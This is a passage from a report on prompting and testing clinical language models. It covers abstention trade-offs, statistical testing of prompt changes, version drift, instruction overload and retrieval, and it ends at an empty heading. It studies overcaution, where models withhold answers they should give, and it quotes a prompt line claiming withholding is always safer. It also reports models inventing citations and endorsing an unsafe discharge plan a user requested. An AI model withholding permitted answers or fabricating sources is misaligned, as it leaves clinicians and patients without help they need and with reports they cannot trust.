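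Real-world estimates of *q* are scarce. One comes from *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026), in which two psychiatrists read 1,048 anonymized notes from a Romanian hospital. Both considered 9% of the notes insufficient for a diagnosis. If *q* were 9%, the prompt would break even when one unsafe answer was as bad as about 1 lost diagnosis for GPT-5.5, 1.6 for Claude, 16 for Grok and 20 for Gemini. The researchers had chosen notes with detailed examinations, so a patient's first message to a chatbot probably lacks information much more often.

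The psychiatrists disagreed about another 10% of the notes, a larger share than they agreed were insufficient. A hospital that estimates its own *q* should therefore have at least two clinicians read the same sample of questions. If they often disagree about whether a question is answerable, no prompt can satisfy both.

### Do other studies find the same trade?

Presacan and colleagues found a clear trade-off between diagnosing from insufficient notes and abstaining on sufficient ones. They told nine models to abstain unless the note supported a reliable diagnosis. Most models still gave a diagnosis for more than 60% of the insufficient notes, and Gemma 3 27B did so for over 90%. Mistral 3.1 24B was more cautious with those notes but also abstained on nearly 60% of the sufficient ones. Only about a tenth of the notes were insufficient, so the error rates on them are less certain than those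 on the sufficient notes.

The researchers also revealed each note one section at a time, starting with the presenting symptoms. When the prompt only asked for a diagnosis, the models usually gave one before the psychiatrists thought there was enough information, and these were less accurate than diagnoses made on time. Telling the models they could wait reduced early diagnoses but increased the number of patients who never received a diagnosis.

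Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, found a much smaller drawback. They gave five models 990 questions from two medical exam collections and removed the correct option from half. The basic prompt already allowed the models to abstain, but they chose a wrong option on about 70% of the unanswerable questions. A safety prompt added an instruction to abstain unless highly confident, because "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." This lowered the rate to 48%.

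On the answerable questions, four of the five models lost an average of one point of accuracy, and the fifth, Grok 3, lost more. Grok 3 also improved the most on the unanswerable MedQA questions, where its rate of wrong choices fell from 75% to 29%. For the other four models, *g* was about 18 and *c* about 1, which gives a break-even share of roughly 5%.

The exam format may explain some of the difference. When the correct answer is among the options, its presence can raise the model's confidence enough for the model to choose it. In an open-ended case, a model told to list missing evidence will nearly always list some, because no patient record is complete, and this may make the model more likely to abstain.

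However, Handler and colleagues also found little sign of excessive caution in open-ended conversations. On 250 HealthBench questions with sufficient context, the models asked for clarification or referred the user elsewhere in 3.5% of replies under both prompts. These conversations used a milder prompt, with instructions to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty if the model lacked information. It also reduced inappropriate answers less, by 4 to 8 points across the full set of 861 questions.

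Without the safety prompt, the models answered 73% to 96% of vague, low-risk questions without asking for clarification. On vague questions about possible emergencies, they failed to escalate appropriately only 5% to 36% of the time. They seem to respond more to signs of danger than to missing information. This matters because serious illnesses can begin with symptoms that look harmless.

A general safety instruction also gives limited protection when a user requests something unsafe. One test described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan under both prompts. Even with the safety prompt, every model gave inappropriate answers to more than half of the 191 deliberately misleading queries. GPT-5.4 was both the main grader for the open-ended tests and one of the models tested,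 so its good results there deserve some caution.

An earlier study, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), reports that a system prompt increased abstention without significantly reducing precision, the share of abstentions that were justified. A model can still withhold more good answers when precision is stable. For example, if justified abstentions rise from 40 to 80 and unjustified ones from 4 to 8, precision stays at 91%, but the model withholds twice as many answers it should have given.

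The same study found that extra training in reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by an average of 24%. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Those models are old, but the finding is a good reason to check whether the final answer abstains rather than look for doubts in the reasoning.

### Does the model notice what is missing?

An instruction to abstain could help a model recognize when information is missing, or it could just make the model abstain more often on every question. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of removing key facts from exam questions and, separately, adding an option to abstain. It measured uncertainty as the number of answers a model had to shortlist for the list to include the correct one 90% of the time. Adding the option generally increased uncertainty far more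 than removing the facts did. An extra option can itself lengthen the shortlist, so this comparison probably exaggerates the difference, but it suggests that models respond more to an option to abstain than to missing information. Worked examples and reasoning steps made little difference to abstention.

The wording of the option to withhold an answer also matters. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct option from difficult published cases and replaced it with one of three alternatives. GPT-5.2 chose the replacement in over 50% of cases when it was "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Guo and colleagues interpret the difference as a lack of humility. Some of the difference may be reasonable, though, because "None of the Above" was literally true, while a model that knew the missing diagnosis would have been wrong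 to say "I don't know".

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. When the researchers removed the correct option from 500 exam questions, GPT-5 chose "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" only 19% of the time. But the questions still contained all their original information, so although GPT-5 should have rejected every remaining answer, insufficient information was a questionable reason for doing so.

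Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added mild cautions to complete questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be missing. They conclude that the cautions made no meaningful difference, and accuracy did stay nearly constant, as it should have, because nothing was missing. But the strongest caution reduced the share of answers that were both wrong and highly confident from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 barely changed, but it already made few such errors.

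*KnowGuard* (2025) argues that a model's assessment of its own knowledge is a poor basis for abstaining, and proposes searching a structured collection of medical facts first. That search requires more than a prompt, and the closest substitute within a prompt is to list the facts a particular task needs. A model may not detect that a dosing question lacks the patient's weight, but it can easily check for weight if the prompt lists it.

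### How to word the instruction

A prompt should tell the model to ask for information, and not merely allow it to abstain. Given only the first section of a psychiatric note and a plain request for a diagnosis, GPT-5.4 sought more information in about a quarter of the cases where it should have, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth, according to Presacan and colleagues. The prompt should also limit withholding to gaps that matter:

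> Before answering, check whether any missing fact would change your advice. If none would, answer the question. If one would, ask for it and say how it would change the advice. Do not give a diagnosis, drug or dose that depends on a missing fact. If the situation could be urgent, first say where to get help and how soon, even if information is missing.

The test in the first sentence is meant to stop the model from withholding an answer because irrelevant information is missing. Explaining how a missing fact would change the advice makes the reply useful even without a definite answer. For example, a doctor can act on "Metformin may be suitable if the eGFR is above 45, but not if it is below 30." The last sentence matters most in a tool for patients, who may not know that their symptoms are dangerous.

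For a narrower task, the developer should replace "any missing fact" with a clinician's list of required facts. A tool that suggests antibiotic doses could require age, weight, allergies, kidney function and pregnancy status. Ordinary software can check whether those fields are filled in before the model receives the question, which is more reliable than prompting the model to check.

The developer should then test the prompt on matched cases, each in a complete version and a version with one essential fact removed. The model should answer the complete version and ask for the missing fact in the other. The test needs the complete versions because a model that always withholds its answer would get a perfect safety score on the incomplete ones. The developer should repeat the test whenever the model changes, because a prompt that lowers one model's accuracy by 2 points can lower another's by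 58.

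## Testing whether a gain is real and lasts

The effects of a prompt differ so much between models that published results can't show whether a new prompt will work in a particular hospital. The hospital has to test the prompt on its own model and the kinds of cases it handles. It should also decide before the test what result would be good enough, because someone who has worked hard on a prompt is likely to accept a weak result.

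### A procedure for accepting or rejecting a prompt

1. Save the current prompt as the baseline, along with the model's version, its settings and the service that runs it.
2. Collect cases with complete information, cases that lack an essential fact, and cases that contain a false premise. Clinicians should write down in advance what a good answer to each would be. Set about a third of the cases aside until the new prompt is final.
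3. Run both prompts on all the cases over the same few days. Run the current prompt a second time to see how many answers change when the prompt does not.
4. Count the answers that the new prompt repairs and those it spoils, separately for each kind of case.
5. Grade every wrong answer by the harm it could do.
6. Have clinicians check a sample without knowing which prompt produced which answer. Include every spoiled answer and a random selection of the rest, since an LLM judge may flag many safe answers.
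7. Repeat the test with the new instruction in other words, and with the questions in other words.
8. Run the test again whenever the model changes.

A reasonable rule is to accept the new prompt if it corrects clearly more answers than it makes wrong, adds no dangerous errors in any group of cases, and keeps most of its gain when someone rewords it. The overall total is not enough to judge a prompt by, because a prompt can help in one setting and do harm in another, as prompts assigning emergency roles did in triage.

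### How much answers change by themselves

Commercial models often give different answers to identical requests. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent the same 70 requests to seven models, each through two services, five times a day for two days. Each request asked whether public documents about a blood glucose meter met a given requirement. The verdict on at least one request changed in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service. GPT-6 Luna, through Microsoft's service, gave different verdicts on 18 of the 70 requests within one day.

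Results can depend on the service running the model as well as on the model itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the passages it cited as evidence on 11 requests through Anthropic's service but on only 1 through Amazon's. A test record is therefore incomplete unless it includes both the model and the service.

Average scores also vary between runs of the same test. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines how well models support clinical claims with quotations, reports three identical runs in which GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 on one measure. A developer who had changed the prompt between the first two runs might have wrongly credited the 8.5-point rise to the new prompt.

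Random variation corrects about as many answers as it spoils, so on average it favours neither prompt, although it can hide a small real gain. But it favours the new prompt if the developer builds the test from answers that clinicians complained about and compares those saved answers with fresh ones. Suppose the current prompt gets one of these cases right half the time. The new prompt would then appear to fix that case half the time, even if its wording were identical. Running both prompts afresh avoids this bias.

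### McNemar's test

Suppose a hospital runs the old and new prompts on the same 300 cases. With the new prompt, 40 wrong answers become right, 20 right answers become wrong, and the correctness of the other 240 doesn't change. The gain is (40 − 20)/300, or 6.7 percentage points.

McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such a split. It ignores the 240 unchanged cases, which favour neither prompt. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 60 changed answers would be as likely to be a repair as a spoiled answer, like the toss of a coin. With *r* repaired and *s* spoiled answers, the test statistic is

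(*r* − *s*)² / (*r* + *s*) = 20² / 60 ≈ 6.7.

A spreadsheet can convert this statistic into a p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the prompts were equally good. In Excel, =CHISQ.DIST.RT(6.67,1) gives a p-value of about 0.01. With 150 cases, of which 20 were repaired and 10 spoiled, the gain is still 6.7 points, but the statistic is 10²/30 ≈ 3.3 and p is about 0.07. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, the hospital would accept the larger test as evidence of a gain and treat the smaller one as inconclusive.

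The number of changed answers matters as much as the number of cases:

| Cases | Repaired | Spoiled | Gain (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40 | 20 | 6.7 | 0.01 |
| 150 | 20 | 10 | 6.7 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 25 | 5 | 6.7 | 0.0003 |
| 300 | 110 | 90 | 6.7 | 0.16 |

In the last row, the new prompt changes two thirds of the outcomes for a net gain of 20, which chance could easily explain. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, as in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026). This more cautious version gives 0.014 and 0.10 for the first two rows.

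When only a few answers change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a different prompt raised the number of flawed cases that Claude Fable 5.1 rejected from 15 to 18 out of 20. This 15-percentage-point rise came from four answers that changed from wrong to right and one that changed from right to wrong. Five coin tosses split 4–1 or more unevenly 12 times in 32, so p is 0.38.

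A hospital can estimate how many cases it needs to test a prompt. According to *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.8 × √(*d*/*n*) at the usual significance cut-off, where *d* is the share of cases whose outcome changes and *n* is the number of cases. If 20% of outcomes change, a test needs 300 cases to detect a gain of about 7 points and about 630 to detect a gain of 5 points. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests 50 to 200 cases for a test that developers run after every edit. A test of that size will detect a large loss but miss most modest gains, so a hospital needs a larger test before it adopts a prompt.

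Trying many prompts weakens the evidence for the best of them. If a prompt writer tries ten useless changes, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one will look significantly better than the baseline. Testing the best prompt on cases set aside beforehand helps catch this, because a prompt that did well by luck will probably lose its advantage on new cases.

### When no harmful answer turns up

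A model that gives no harmful answers in a test may still give some in use. If 1% of its answers are harmful, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a true rate of about 1% is still just plausible after such a result. Under the rule of three, when an event never occurs in *n* cases, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For no changes in 70 requests, the rule gives 4.3%, close to the 4.2% from Suzuki's more exact calculation.

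At a rate of 1%, a tool that answers 5,000 questions a month would give 50 harmful answers a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require 3,000 test cases with no harmful answers.

The test cases must all be different. Running 30 cases ten times each doesn't count as 300, because harmful errors tend to recur on the same questions. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions. On each of the 15 most dangerous questions, between 18 and 33 models chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient. A test that happened to leave out such questions could show no harmful errors, so clinicians should add cases they expect the model to get wrong.

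### Counting errors by the harm they could do

A tool's hallucination rate can fall sharply without the tool becoming safer. In their orthodontic audit, Allaf and Ozcan put 100 questions to five models and found a hallucination in 89.8% of the 500 answers. Only 13.0% of the answers contained something that could change a treatment decision, such as a detailed account of a protocol that does not exist. Untraceable citations were by far the most common fault. In 78 answers, the only fault was a citation that the checking program failed to look up.

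Hallucination rates ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3, but the rates of errors that could affect treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%. Llama cited almost 11 references per answer, about half of which were missing from the databases, while Claude cited three per answer, of which 16% were missing. A developer who added "Do not cite references" to the prompt could therefore report a much lower hallucination rate without reducing the errors that could affect treatment.

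Allaf and Ozcan defined the severity levels themselves, after their main analysis. The gap between the two rates still persisted under all six definitions they tried, but it narrowed from about eightfold to twofold. The rates do not apply to everyday use, because 45 of the questions contained something invented.

The audit also shows why clinicians should check what software flags. A program flagged 53 answers for unsupported numbers, but the two orthodontists found an incorrect number in only 9. Most of the other answers contained acceptable figures without a source.

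For multiple-choice tests, clinicians can grade the severity of each wrong option before any model answers. In the radiology study by Wind and colleagues, a radiologist labelled every wrong option by whether acting on it could cause serious harm. Averaged over the 34 models, replacing simple document retrieval with a more elaborate method raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1% but also raised high-risk errors from 9.6% to 10.3%.

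The same thing can happen with a prompt. Suppose that, in the 300-case example, 2 of the 40 repaired answers had been dangerous, and 6 of the 20 spoiled answers are dangerous now. The new prompt is more accurate but gives four more dangerous answers. McNemar's test on these eight changes gives p = 0.29, so chance could explain the increase, but a test with so few dangerous answers could easily miss a real one. Clinicians should therefore read all six new dangerous answers before anyone accepts the prompt.

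### Cases in patients' own words

Clinicians usually write test cases in their own style, which can make a model look more accurate than it will be with patients. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in a clinical style and in two patients' voices. One patient describes the illness through worries about money and work, the other through family, tradition and bodily metaphors. A second check confirmed that every original fact was still there, and three physicians found no missing or altered facts in a sample of 300 retellings.

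All 12 models in the study were less accurate with the patients' versions, and average accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points, from 63.5% to about 54%. In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Most models chose the right diagnosis when the case included the phrase "no hallucinations", but with the patient's wording, most chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for visual hallucinations.

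Singh and colleagues then tried to recover the loss by changing the prompt. They asked for reasoning steps, told the model to ignore how the patient spoke, and combined the two. They also had the model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case and then answer from the rewrite. The table gives averages for the 11 models that could do this.

| Method | Accuracy, clinical version | Accuracy, patients' versions | Gap (points) |
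|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reasoning steps | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Both | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewriting first | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

The best single prompt closed only 22% of the accuracy gap between the clinical version and patients' own accounts. The instruction to ignore the patient's style narrowed the gap mainly by lowering accuracy on the clinical version, which did not help patients. Rewriting halved the gap, but 34% of the rewrites of patients' accounts stated an age that the patient had not given, and some added blood pressures, test results or doses. If a clinic uses rewriting, the clinician should still see the original account.

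The combined prompt raised accuracy by 4.0 points, about as much as rewriting did. Singh and colleagues conclude that prompting barely helps, which is true of the gap, but accuracy matters more to a patient. Based on the shares of changed answers in the paper, for every 100 patient versions the combined prompt corrected roughly 14 answers and turned 10 from right to wrong. A hospital would need about 1,200 cases to have a good chance of detecting a 4-point gain of this kind.

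The patients' versions were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and the software wrote them with more randomness, so speaking style may not be the only cause of the loss. Length alone didn't explain it. Missing facts didn't explain it either, because the models still lost 6.8 points on 84 retellings that included the whole original case. The largest model tested had 24 billion weights, so the loss could be smaller in leading commercial models.

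### Questions that lean one way

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions about treatments, one phrased as a hopeful patient might ask it ("How effective is it?") and the other as a sceptical patient might ("How ineffective is it?"). Both versions came with the same summaries of clinical trials. An LLM judge then recorded whether each answer described the medical outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain.

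The two answers agreed in 72.0% of the pairs with opposite framing, and in 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. The framing therefore added about 4 disagreements per 100 pairs to the 24 that occurred anyway. Without the repeated question, a reader might have attributed all 28 to the framing.

The difference widened when the patient kept pressing the same view over four messages. Agreement was then 78.4% for repeated conversations and 70.7% for oppositely framed ones. Replacing technical terms with plain language had no significant effect.

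Some of the framing effect may be legitimate, because faithful answers to a positive and a negative question could emphasize different findings. For example, one pair of questions asks whether studies show that a treatment is good for a condition and whether they show that it is harmful. The researchers also repeated only the positive questions, so they could not tell whether negative questions produce less stable answers in general. Even so, a test set should include both framings, especially for a tool that patients use.

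Other rewordings can change individual answers without changing overall accuracy. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems that read pathology images, but it changed 8% to 23% of their answers.

A reworded case must still describe the same patient. Many programs that compare texts rate "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as similar. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a program that checks whether each version logically implies the other, followed by an LLM judge and a clinician's audit. A hospital with a few hundred cases could simply ask a clinician to read them all.

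### When the model changes

A prompt that has passed its test can stop working without anyone editing it, because providers update their models. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compares chatbots' answers to the same 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed seven answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four. Some of the new answers were closer to the guidelines and others further away. A few of these changes may have been ordinary variation, but larger tests have also found drift. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, GPT-4 classified patients' outcomes from telephone interviews using the same prompt in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025, and its accuracy differed significantly between the dates.

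*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines six updates and finds that average accuracy can rise even when the new version gets some previously correct answers wrong. No single warning sign, such as low confidence, reliably identified those answers, so the hospital has to rerun the whole test, not just the cases that seem doubtful.

Detailed prompts may need more upkeep than simple ones. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares two prompts for judging search results, one plain and one built around a detailed rubric. In nearly all of the six model families, model updates turned many more correct answers into wrong ones under the rubric prompt. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison with clinical prompts.

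If the provider allows it, the hospital should keep using a fixed version and test the new one before switching. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* recommends this after finding that newer models were better on average but varied too much for the release date to be a reliable guide. Results can still change under a fixed version name. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts all day, then changed one or two the next day. Running a small set of cases every week would help reveal larger shifts.

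When testing a new model version, the developer should run it with and without each important instruction. The comparison might show that an instruction has become unnecessary, or that it matters more than before. For example, without a warning in the prompt, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on fabricated details, but with one it did better.

### Longer answers and delays

An elaborate prompt can more than triple token use. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering Strategies in Microsatellite Instability Cancers*, Gemini 2.5 Pro used an average of 560 tokens per multiple-choice question with a plain prompt, 1,044 with a chain-of-thought prompt and 1,949 with a prompt that simulated several experts. It generally used more tokens on open-ended questions, and the number varied more, which makes the cost harder to predict.

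Longer prompts and answers do not reliably improve accuracy. *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* reports that asking for reasoning steps roughly doubled the length of answers and increased the delay by 60%, but longer answers were no more likely to give the correct diagnosis first. The reported delays, 35 and 56 milliseconds, are implausibly short, so only their ratio may be informative. In Wind and colleagues' radiology test, filling the prompt with as many retrieved passages as it could hold increased the average response time from 18 to 27 seconds, while accuracy rose only from 73.5% to 74.0%.

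The time clinicians spend reading longer answers may cost more than the extra tokens. Afrasyab's evidence-checking prompt typically added 43 words to an answer, which take about 11 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, or 18 minutes over 100 answers. That time is probably well spent if the prompt corrects seven more of those answers than it makes wrong. If it corrects only one more, the hospital might do better to use the time for checking answers.

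### Instructions that interfere with one another

People tend to add a line to the system prompt each time they notice an error, and a model follows each line less reliably as the number of lines grows. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models between 1 and 20 instructions at a time, such as a word limit or a required heading. With one instruction, the models complied about 96% of the time. With five, they followed 82% to 85% of the instructions. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

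Part of this decline was unavoidable, because the researchers combined instructions at random and some contradicted each other. For example, a model cannot follow one instruction to write valid JSON, a strict data format, and another to add headings. But about 12% of the compatible pairs also failed more often than expected from how well the models followed each instruction alone. Having a model reorganize the instructions and state which should take priority raised compliance by 11 points in GPT-5-mini but made no clear difference in Claude Sonnet.

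Very long lists of rules are even worse. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models with 10 to 160 rules, and by 80 rules no model produced an answer that followed all of them. A model can fail this test while still following most of the rules. If it follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, it would follow all of them in less than 2% of its answers. In a clinical prompt, though, missing even one rule could be serious, for example if that rule is about allergies.

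Extra rules can also make a model worse at the task itself. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment in which requirements about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. Commey added generic rules to a prompt for answering questions from supplied documents, and the number of answers from a small Qwen model that met the requirements fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Only four answers had failed before, so the rules repaired at most four and spoiled at least 17. McNemar's test gives p below 0.001 whether the rules repaired none of those four or all of them, so 30 cases can be enough to detect a serious loss.

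None of these experiments used clinical prompts, so the number of instructions a medical system can safely handle is unknown. Developers should test the complete system prompt whenever they add a line, and also try removing old lines. Ordinary software can handle many formatting tasks, such as converting the answer to JSON, which leaves fewer instructions in the prompt to interfere with the clinical ones.

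## Comparing prompting with retrieval

Retrieval adds passages from a collection of documents to the prompt, so it can supply facts that the model never learned, which even a carefully tested instruction cannot do.

### How retrieval works

The hospital first chooses the documents, such as current guidelines and its own protocols, and software splits them into passages. Pawlik and Deniziak (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, started with 18 medical textbooks, about 12.7 million tokens. They split these into passages of 250 tokens, each repeating the last 50 tokens of the one before, so that a short sentence crossing a boundary would appear whole in at least one passage. A new passage began every 200 tokens, which gives roughly 63,500 passages.

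A small model then turns each passage into a list of numbers (768 of them in this system), so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and compares its list *q* with each passage's list *p*:

similarity = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + …) / (length of *q* × length of *p*)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. Pawlik and Deniziak's software took the 15 most similar passages, used a second program to compare them more closely with the question, and put the best five into the prompt. The model answered using the question and those five passages out of 63,500, so the answer depended heavily on whether the search had picked the right ones.

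The size of the passages affects how well the search works. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 83% for finding the right paragraphs and 72.5% for the right sentences. Short passages can also lose their meaning. "Halve the dose" is dangerous without the previous sentence, which says that it applies to patients with kidney failure.

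The success of retrieval also depends on the search method. *Verifiable by Construction* compares several ways of finding the guideline section from which a question was written. A keyword search placed that section among its top five results for 72.5% of questions, and a search using number lists did so for 79.7%. When Claude Sonnet 5 instead read a short summary of every section and chose about four, it included the right one for 93.2% of questions. These figures are slightly too low because another section sometimes answers the question equally well.

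### Facts that are rare, local or new

Retrieval helps most when the model is unlikely to have learned the fact. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tests models on unusual cases that guidelines do not cover. GPT-5.2 scored 56.0 without retrieval and 77.0 when a keyword search added one published case report to the prompt. Six other models gained between about 19 and 26 points from a single report. GPT-5.2 scored 89.8 when the prompt was guaranteed to include the right report, so it lost about 13 points to imperfect searching. Even with the right report, it still got some cases wrong.

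The gains from retrieval are smaller for common medical knowledge. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found only modest improvements in five open models, and suggests that retrieval may help more with specialised facts than with everyday health questions, which models can often answer from training.

Retrieval also gives the clinician a source to check, which an instruction alone cannot do. Even so, the software should not let the model write its own reference list. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B passages to cite, but 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's were not from those passages. The researchers could not confirm 77% of those extra Llama references, many of which had invented titles or authors. A simple program can reject any reference that is not among the retrieved passages.

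### Drug information for prescription review

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had an open model, Qwen3-14B, review the same 213 prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital twice. In one run, the model relied on what it had learned in training. In the other, software looked up each drug's code in a table of 583 package inserts and copied the drug's approved uses, doses, contraindications, interactions and precautions into the prompt. Senior pharmacists counted a hallucination whenever the model contradicted the package insert or established clinical guidance.

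The share of prescriptions with a hallucination fell from 19.7% (42 prescriptions) to 4.7% (10). The added information eliminated hallucinations in 33 reviews and introduced them in one, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nine reviews contained a hallucination both times.

Most of the remaining errors concerned drug interactions. In the plain run, 26 hallucinations were about doses or approved uses and 16 were invented interactions. With the inserts, interaction errors halved to eight and all other errors fell to two. A single insert usually states the dose, but the model has to compare several inserts to judge an interaction. Most of the remaining errors were in prescriptions for more than two drugs. None of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction, so the study can't show whether the system would catch a real one.

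The study may overstate the benefit of the added facts. The model received the package insert, which was also the main standard the pharmacists used to judge its output. The prompt with the inserts also contained review rules, and if the plain run lacked them, some of the gain came from those rules.

### Added facts and added rules

*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 with the same instructions each time, changing only the attached files. The model read 100 reports of operations on meningiomas, tumours in the lining of the brain, and listed the procedure codes that German hospitals use for billing. The study counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist or if it was real but matched to the wrong procedure.

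| Attached files | Reports coded correctly (of 100) | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 |
| Official catalogue of codes | 44 | 51 |
| Rules for the most common codes | 79 | 8 |
| Phrases from 50 earlier reports, with their codes | 70 | 2 |
| All three | 86 | 6 |

(The paper also lists 66 wrongly coded reports for each of the first two rows, which cannot be right if 44 out of 100 were correct.)

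The official catalogue halved the hallucinations, perhaps because it lists which codes exist, but it did not increase the number of correctly coded reports. It is 662 pages long and, as Lehmann and colleagues point out, describes the codes but gives the model too little help interpreting them. The rules are much shorter and list when each common code applies and when it does not.

The rules combine instructions with local knowledge, so the experiment can't fully separate the two. The researchers judged every answer against the hospital's own final coding, so some of what the rules and phrases supplied was probably local habit. GPT-5 could hardly have learned that in training, and another hospital would have to write its own rules and phrases. Still, the catalogue result suggests that a model given a large reference work won't necessarily apply it correctly.

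### Why the prompt still matters

Pawlik and Deniziak tested four prompts on 500 MedQA questions, using six open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters. All the prompts except the baseline included textbook passages. The neutral prompt instructed the model to use the passages, the citation prompt required a source for every claim, and the expert prompt required several stages of clinical reasoning and a final check.

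The neutral and citation prompts generally produced more correct answers than the baseline. The expert prompt, which also included textbook passages, substantially lowered accuracy in all six models. Some of these differences may come from formatting. The scoring program looked for the word "Answer:" followed by a letter, so a model that often failed to use this format in the baseline run would have scored badly even if its answers were correct. The largest gain, 41.2 percentage points for Gemma 2 27B, seems too large to come from the textbook passages alone.

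Models told to cite their sources still went beyond the retrieved passages. Under the citation prompt, a program still classed 87% to 88% of the sentences from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as unsupported. That figure overstates the problem because the program compared strings of letters instead of meanings and checked only the retrieved passages. It could flag a correct paraphrase, or a sentence that repeated the patient's symptoms from the question. A more worrying problem is that some models cited sources that did not exist. Pawlik and Deniziak recommend the citation prompt for critical uses because it makes claims traceable. That argument is reasonable, but their measurements don't show that the prompt made the answers more truthful.

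Word-for-word quotations are easier to check than citations, since software can confirm that the words appear in the source. *Verifiable by Construction* tests quotations on 222 questions about four heart and diabetes guidelines. For each question, all 14 models received the same guideline sections and had to attach a quotation to every claim. Eleven of them attached a genuine quotation to at least 90% of their claims.

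However, a genuine quotation often supported only part of the claim. Depending on the model, the quotations fully supported 33.8% to 79.0% of the claims that had one, according to an LLM judge whose verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised a woman to take low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quotation confirmed the drug and the dose but not the week, a gap that a busy clinician could easily miss.

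The researchers then replaced the instruction to give "a SHORT verbatim passage" with one to give a passage "that supports EVERY point the claim makes". Full support rose in every model, by 11.3 points on average, and the quotations became 1.27 times as long.

The gain is somewhat smaller if the count includes claims without a genuine quotation. By that measure, 13 models improved, but GPT-4.1-mini fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because it attached genuine quotations to fewer claims. The average gain was about 9 points over the first run of the original prompt and about 7 over the average of its three runs. Each of those 13 models did better than in any of its three original runs, so random variation is unlikely to explain the improvement.

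The prompt for a retrieval system could therefore read:

> Answer only from the passages below. After each claim, quote the exact words that support every part of it, including doses, timing and patient groups. If passages disagree, say so and give the date of each. If the passages do not answer the question, write "Not found in these documents".

The prompt's last sentence, like other instructions to abstain, can make the model withhold correct answers. If the search misses the right section for 7% of questions, a model that follows this prompt will decline to answer most of them, including some it could have answered correctly from training.

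### How retrieval goes wrong

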